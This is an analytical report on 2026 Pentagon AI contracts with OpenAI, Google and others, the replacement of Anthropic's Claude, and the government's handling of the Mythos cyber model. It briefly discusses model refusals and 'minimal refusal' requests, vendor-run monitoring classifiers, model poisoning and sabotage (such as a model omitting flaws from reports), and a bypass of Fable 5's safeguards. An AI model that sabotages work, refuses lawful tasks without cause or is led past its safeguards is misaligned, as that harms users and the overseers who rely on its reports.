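OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the best record of the terms and reproduces several clauses. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety protocols. OpenAI also announced three "red lines", saying it would not let the Pentagon use its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens in a "social credit" system. The first two are the limits Anthropic had insisted on.

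OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because of how it deploys its model. The model runs only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring that enforce its rules, and can update the classifiers in it. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help government users, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says it can therefore verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic did not have comparable visibility into how the Pentagon used Claude.

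This arrangement fits poorly with the Pentagon's stated reasons for excluding Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour mid-operation, which it had no means of doing. A vendor that runs and updates the filters around its model could do something close to that, for example by tightening a classifier to block requests it allowed the day before. Michael also said on a podcast in March that a rogue developer could "poison the model", which is a risk at any company. The Pentagon may have kept the right to approve each update, which would make OpenAI's arrangement much safer for it.

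The contract papers released so far do not make clear who has final authority. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The government blacked out all of the section headed "System Oversight" in the OpenAI amendment of 27 February. A readable passage allows OpenAI's engineers to work at "combatant commands", the headquarters that direct US forces in the field.

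OpenAI and the Pentagon revised the agreement within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not specify how much constrained monitoring it allowed. On 2 March they added a clause that forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

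The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Intelligence agencies had been among Claude's first users, so OpenAI's model probably could not take over all of Claude's work at first.

### Whether OpenAI's limits bind

Critics doubt that these clauses forbid much that the law allows. The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. The blogger drew337494 points out in *Perfectly Transparent* that the contract cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, only as requiring rigorous testing, not as a ban.

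OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. The published text supports this only in part, because it gives a date for the directive (25 January 2023) but not for "Department policy".

OpenAI's technical argument is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only agreement does not permit. This is true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but it is less convincing for a missile battery on the ground with a reliable connection. There, a model in the cloud could identify the target, decide to attack and send the order to fire, and OpenAI would be relying on its filters and staff to detect that use.

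The March revision strengthened the surveillance clause. US agencies can often lawfully buy personal data without a warrant, so a promise not to track Americans with purchased data goes further than a promise to obey the law. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude unplanned surveillance, the same concern Anthropic had raised about Claude.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but a vendor that has watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic over a contract dispute may hesitate to do so. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement includes all three red lines.

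Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, including decisions about a model's safeguards. The Pentagon made a similar argument against Anthropic, but it wanted fewer restrictions, while Khlaaf wants independent assessment of the risks.

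### Google's agreement and the others

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to put Gemini on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The amendment's terms are less certain than OpenAI's because they come from press reports. The Information first described them, citing an unnamed person, and a source confirmed to Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use".

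The contract reportedly states limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over how the government uses Gemini. It also requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

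| | Anthropic, before its exclusion | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those its usage policy does not prohibit | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Stated limits | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | No intentional domestic surveillance; no autonomous weapons or high-stakes decisions where the rules require a human | Limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight |
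| Control of filters and refusals | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it once installed | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must adjust settings when the government asks |
| Vendor's view of how the Pentagon uses the model | None directly | Classifiers and cleared staff | Not public |
| Where the terms come from | Court records | Clauses published by OpenAI | Press reports citing unnamed people |

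Google's terms address the Pentagon's complaint about refusals most directly. If Gemini's filters block a lawful request, the Pentagon can have Google change them. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon has to persuade OpenAI to make such a change. Gemini could still refuse some requests after its filters are changed, because changing a filter does not necessarily change what the model learned in training.

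The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 Google employees had urged the company's chief executive to reject classified military work, in an open letter published hours before news of the deal broke. A similar protest in 2018 led Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. This time, the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, according to another Fortune (2026) report. Google still turns down some military projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But it has reportedly given up the power to stop the Pentagon from using Gemini in the Pentagon's own lawful projects.

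Fortune also reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. By then vendors had commercial reasons to sign, since their competitors had agreed and Anthropic had lost its place for refusing. xAI's contract for classified work is not public.

The documents The Intercept has received about Google and xAI contain no "System Oversight" section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less control than OpenAI, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

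### The request for fewer refusals

One of the released documents is a version of OpenAI's prototype contract, numbered P00003. Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, three weeks before the agreement on classified networks.

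OpenAI denies ever accepting the phrase. Evans told The Intercept that the document was an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The government's handling of the document weakens these denials somewhat. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard the confirmation, and days later said that the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct one but gave no date. But an official could have sent the wrong file by mistake and confirmed it without checking, so only the signed contract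 could settle the matter. The Intercept also has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued in 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles.

The signed amendment of 27 February still has the heading about refining "Mission Models", but the government has redacted the text below it, so the amendment neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's account.

Both sides agree that the Pentagon asked for the language. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few or no safeguards, but removing mistaken refusals can also lower a model's refusal rate. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse classified material less often while keeping its two limits, and nobody took this to mean a model without safeguards. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help set priorities for drone strikes. A military planner may need such help for a lawful operation, so a model for military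 use would have to refuse less often than the public one.

The phrase does not distinguish a mistaken refusal from a justified one. A contract could set a low refusal rate for a list of legitimate tasks and a high one for prohibited tasks, and testers could measure both. The parts of the document that the government released contain no such list. OpenAI said in its public statement that it will not provide models with their "guardrails off" or remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

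### Moving the classified work

While it prepared the replacements, the Pentagon kept using Claude during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The hardest system to change was probably the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting software that Palantir built on the work of Project Maven. Palantir had used Claude to develop many of Maven's prompts and workflows (the instructions that guide a model through a task in several steps), according to Reuters sources cited in Startmag's *The Pentagon drops Anthropic and puts Palantir in difficulty*. A prompt that works well with one model often works less well with another, so each one needs retesting and perhaps rewriting.

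OpenAI also had no way onto the classified networks at first. When it made its agreement, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, which cited The New York Times. The Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude in June.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other software had moved "months ago". The chief information officer's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed about a week before he spoke. Michael did not say how he calculated the 90%. If it is a share of systems, the remaining 10% might include the hardest ones to move. If it is a share of use, a few heavily used systems such as Maven could account for most of it.

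Two accounts from October differ on whether the Pentagon had finished replacing Anthropic's AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS on 11 October that it had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was "far from clear" that the military had given up Anthropic's technology.

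Sankar is better placed to know, at least about Palantir's software, although his company has an interest in showing that it can change models without trouble. Toh and Mullins base their claim that the military was struggling to remove Claude on press reports from March, when the work had barely begun. The evidence therefore favours Sankar on Maven, but it is less informative about smaller systems run by other contractors. Toh and Mullins also ask whether the replacements are adequate, and a model that has been installed can still perform worse than Claude.

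### What users gained and lost

Michael said the change had "been great". According to him, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He was passing on other people's opinions and had reason to present the move as a success. Users may also have preferred ChatGPT because it was newer. An installed model does not improve, and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic in March, so they were probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude.

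The main known loss from replacing Claude is the months that staff and contractors spent rebuilding and testing software that already worked. No one has published measurements comparing how accurately Claude and its replacements summarize intelligence or identify targets.

More figures may not be available soon. In November, Trump had the Pentagon's AI office renamed the Super Intelligence Office, and experts urged it to tell the public as much as it had under its old name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

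### GenAI.mil is a separate, unclassified platform

Press accounts of the replacement sometimes include opinions about GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on the platform, and the Pentagon planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan to add Claude, so the other models on GenAI.mil did not replace it there.

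GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT joined on 31 August with Grok, also at impact level 5. OpenAI's version offers chat, file uploads and custom assistants for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* also suggests using it to summarize policy documents and draft contracts.

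The Pentagon asked for all lawful uses on this platform too, and OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). The term matters much less here than on a classified network, where a model may help to choose targets. One source told Axios that people would use the models on this platform to make PowerPoint slides a little faster, not to develop autonomous weapons (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

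Users' opinions of GenAI.mil vary. One official told Vincent that their team must run all work through AI at least once before presenting it, partly so that people learn the skill. The official who worked far faster with Claude at home was also talking about GenAI.mil. Neither remark is evidence about how well ChatGPT or Grok has replaced Claude inside Maven.

### The case for several vendors, and its costs

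Michael said that, whatever one thought of Anthropic, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". He argued that the leading model changes from month to month, so a military tied to one vendor may have a model that has fallen behind. When Google signed, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority. With several models installed, an officer can try another model if one refuses a request. The Pentagon can also bargain from a stronger position if a vendor insists on a term the Pentagon dislikes.

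Suppose each vendor has a one in ten chance of becoming unavailable in a given year because of a dispute, a failed test or a court order. The Pentagon would have a 10% chance of losing all service if it relied on one vendor, but a 0.1% chance (0.1³) if it used three whose troubles were unrelated. Much of that benefit disappears if one cause, such as a failure in a shared cloud, can affect all three. A spare model also helps only if contractors keep their prompts and software working with it.

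Using several models raises the chance that at least one has a hidden fault. If each of three models has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Analysts may catch a fault in one model by comparing its answers with another's, but only if they run the same question through both. Each model also needs its own tests, approvals and updates, and the Pentagon has to do this work for every new version.

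The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all call for "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the companies are supposed to help the Pentagon understand what dangers future models may bring. In return, the Pentagon may give them test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans. Khlaaf calls it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products. The companies know their models best, but adding vendors gives more of them access to sensitive information and does not solve this problem if all of them would rather sell the next model than warn against it.

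Even with competing models to choose from, the Pentagon still depends on the companies that connect them. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers helped pay for its development. The Pentagon can replace Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven, but replacing Maven would mean moving the data, the tools and the people trained on them. Toh and Mullins recommend that the government rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain such systems, especially the data behind them, while still buying commercial technology where it saves money. They accept that this would be less efficient at first and that the government would have to pay for expert staff before it saved any money.

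## Mythos: a model sought by the government that excluded its maker

Officials who objected to Claude, DeepSeek or Grok worried about what might go wrong when the government used the model. A very capable model can also be a national-security risk when someone else uses it. The main fear is cyberattacks. A model that finds unknown flaws in software and works out how to exploit them could help its user break into a bank, a power grid or a military network, even if it has passed every test of honesty and reliability.

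Keeping such a model off government networks does not reduce this danger. Officials have to limit who else can use it. They also have good reason to want it themselves, because defenders must find the same flaws to repair them. The government faced this problem with Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, five weeks after Hegseth had formally excluded the company from Pentagon purchases.

### What Mythos could do and who received it

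Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. It is a general-purpose model, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

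These figures come from Anthropic, the model's maker. Anthropic published the details of some flaws that developers had already repaired, so outsiders could check those. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it had found. One administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". The independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for caution in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

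Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and at this stage it alone decided whom to trust with the model. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. It promised up to $100 million in free use. The company hoped to sell models this capable widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

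### Government use during the exclusion

The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company received Mythos, and later gave government partners access. Agencies began asking the White House Office of Management and Budget whether they could use it. On 17 April, Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, to discuss government use of the model. Both sides called the meeting productive.

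By then the courts had freed civilian agencies to use Anthropic's models but had left the Pentagon's exclusion in place.

Two days after the White House meeting, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos. It cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that use was spreading within the department. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Lin's August order also says the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, but it relies on news reports and so does not independently confirm this. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's February order.

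It is not publicly known what the NSA did with the model or whether it ran on a classified network. Most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants through its own online service and through commercial clouds, and an agency could use either without installing anything on a classified network.

There may be a legal explanation for the NSA's use of Mythos. The exclusion concerns purchases, and the NSA may not have bought anything, since Anthropic says it committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products was also still months away, though the delay was meant for phasing out old models, not adopting a new one. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the apparent contradiction.

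### Testing before release and the June executive order

Meanwhile, the administration was deciding how to handle other models as capable as Mythos. On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department office that had tested DeepSeek, examine their unreleased models for national security risks, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026).

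Trump signed a broader executive order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

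Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The 30 days come before this release to partners, not before public release as press accounts often suggest, so the public might wait longer. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says its section on frontier models should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit.

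Other parts of the order cover the use of the same models for defence. The Department of Homeland Security is to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and others to coordinate how flaws are found and fixes distributed. Some coordination is probably necessary, since a model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks can overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

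### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models the company had just released. These were Mythos 5, to which Anthropic tightly limited access, and Fable 5, a restricted version for general use. The order covered even foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

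The government did not publish its order, so the fullest account of its reasons is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways around them. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that US officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch; if so, that cooperation did not prevent the recall.

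Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

The likely legal basis for the Anthropic order is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done so for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

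Trump's executive order did not prevent this, because it leaves intact any authority that agencies already have by law, though it creates no licensing power. A developer therefore cannot take "voluntary" as a promise that nobody will stop a release.

The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. OpenAI's experience makes it less likely that the government singled Anthropic out because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, as some observers suspected. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, and officials approved access one partner at a time, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The government still treated OpenAI more gently,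 making a request before its launch rather than issuing an order afterward, as it did with Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework of August

The White House completed the voluntary framework in early August. On 4 August, it went through the framework with more than ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies agreed to it, though according to 高 it was unclear after the meeting whether the text was final.

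The administration has not published the framework, so what is known about it comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it. They told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These precautions matter because a stolen copy would give the thief the abilities the review is meant to control. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review together, and no single office would be responsible for the result.

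Open-weight models are exempt, although they need a check before release more than closed models do, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The exemption is easy to defend while the most capable models are closed. Chinese developers of open-weight models would have little reason to join an American scheme anyway.

The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. Asked about this, a White House official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the benchmark secret is useful because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to see why the public should not know who reviews a model, what the reviewers may do with it and how a company can dispute their findings.

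Smaller developers complained that they could not tell whether the rules would apply to them. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the June order against Anthropic.

On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a further agreement. It commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls, and relies on them to regulate themselves.

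| Measure in 2026 | What it involves | Who can hold back a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Three companies let CAISI test unreleased models | The developer |
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive a model | The developer |
| Commerce Department order, 12 to 30 June | No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department |
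| Request to OpenAI, late June | GPT-5.6 goes first to trusted partners | Officials, with OpenAI's cooperation |
| White House framework, August | Voluntary review of closed models in secure storage | The developer, as far as press reports show |
| Joint commitment, 30 September | Independent audits and internal controls | The developer |

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. The events of June support her view. The main legal uncertainty is how far the Commerce Department's power extends, particularly over a release limited to Americans, which export law may not cover.

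Anthropic also continues to restrict access by its own choice. In October it replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals it has vetted. The tiers include a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

### Inconsistency or different risks

Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really believe Anthropic would poison its software. An unnamed administration official offered another explanation in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), in which each agency was judging a different risk. The official said the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on military use, but the Department of Energy has no reason to care about those limits and is worried about a Chinese attack on the power grid.

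This explanation works well for the civilian agencies but less well for the NSA, where the answer depends on which of the Pentagon's fears one considers.

One fear was that, in the middle of an operation, Claude would refuse a task or Anthropic's terms would forbid it. Either problem matters much less when an engineer is scanning software for flaws, because the engineer can try another tool the same afternoon. The Pentagon could sensibly keep Claude out of targeting and still use Mythos to protect its computers.

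The other fear was sabotage, and using a model to scan software for flaws is one of the worst uses to allow if the model might be sabotaged. It has access to an agency's code and can find the weaknesses in it. A sabotaged model could leave a chosen flaw out of its report or suggest a repair that creates a new one. Engineers cannot easily notice an omitted flaw, even if they check every flaw the model reports. If the NSA reached Mythos through an outside cloud, it also gave up some of the isolation that had protected Claude Gov.

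An agency can study a model without trusting it. The NSA may have wanted to learn what foreign hackers could do with Mythos, and it could have tested the model on software that contained no secrets. A second official told Axios that the government has a responsibility to evaluate every model. Evaluation would explain the NSA's work, but not the reports of wider use in the Pentagon or of the budget office preparing rules for agencies to adopt Mythos.

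Even Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, described a different danger when he spoke about Mythos on 4 June. He was worried about who else might use the model. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he counted Mythos among the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing and urged them to be careful. His worry is compatible with his earlier demand that Anthropic drop its limits on the military, since a government can want a weapon for itself and still want its maker to keep it from others.

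Mythos is limited evidence about the original decision to exclude Anthropic, because the company announced the model only afterward. Officials may have changed their minds once they saw what it could do. The White House and the Pentagon may also have disagreed. An official told Axios in April that talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon.

The Mythos episode therefore weakens the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur far more than the claim that its models might be unreliable in combat. The D.C. Circuit needed only the claim about reliability to uphold the exclusion in September. But both statutes also require a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. If the NSA could use Mythos safely for some work, the Pentagon could perhaps have barred Claude from military operations and allowed its other uses.
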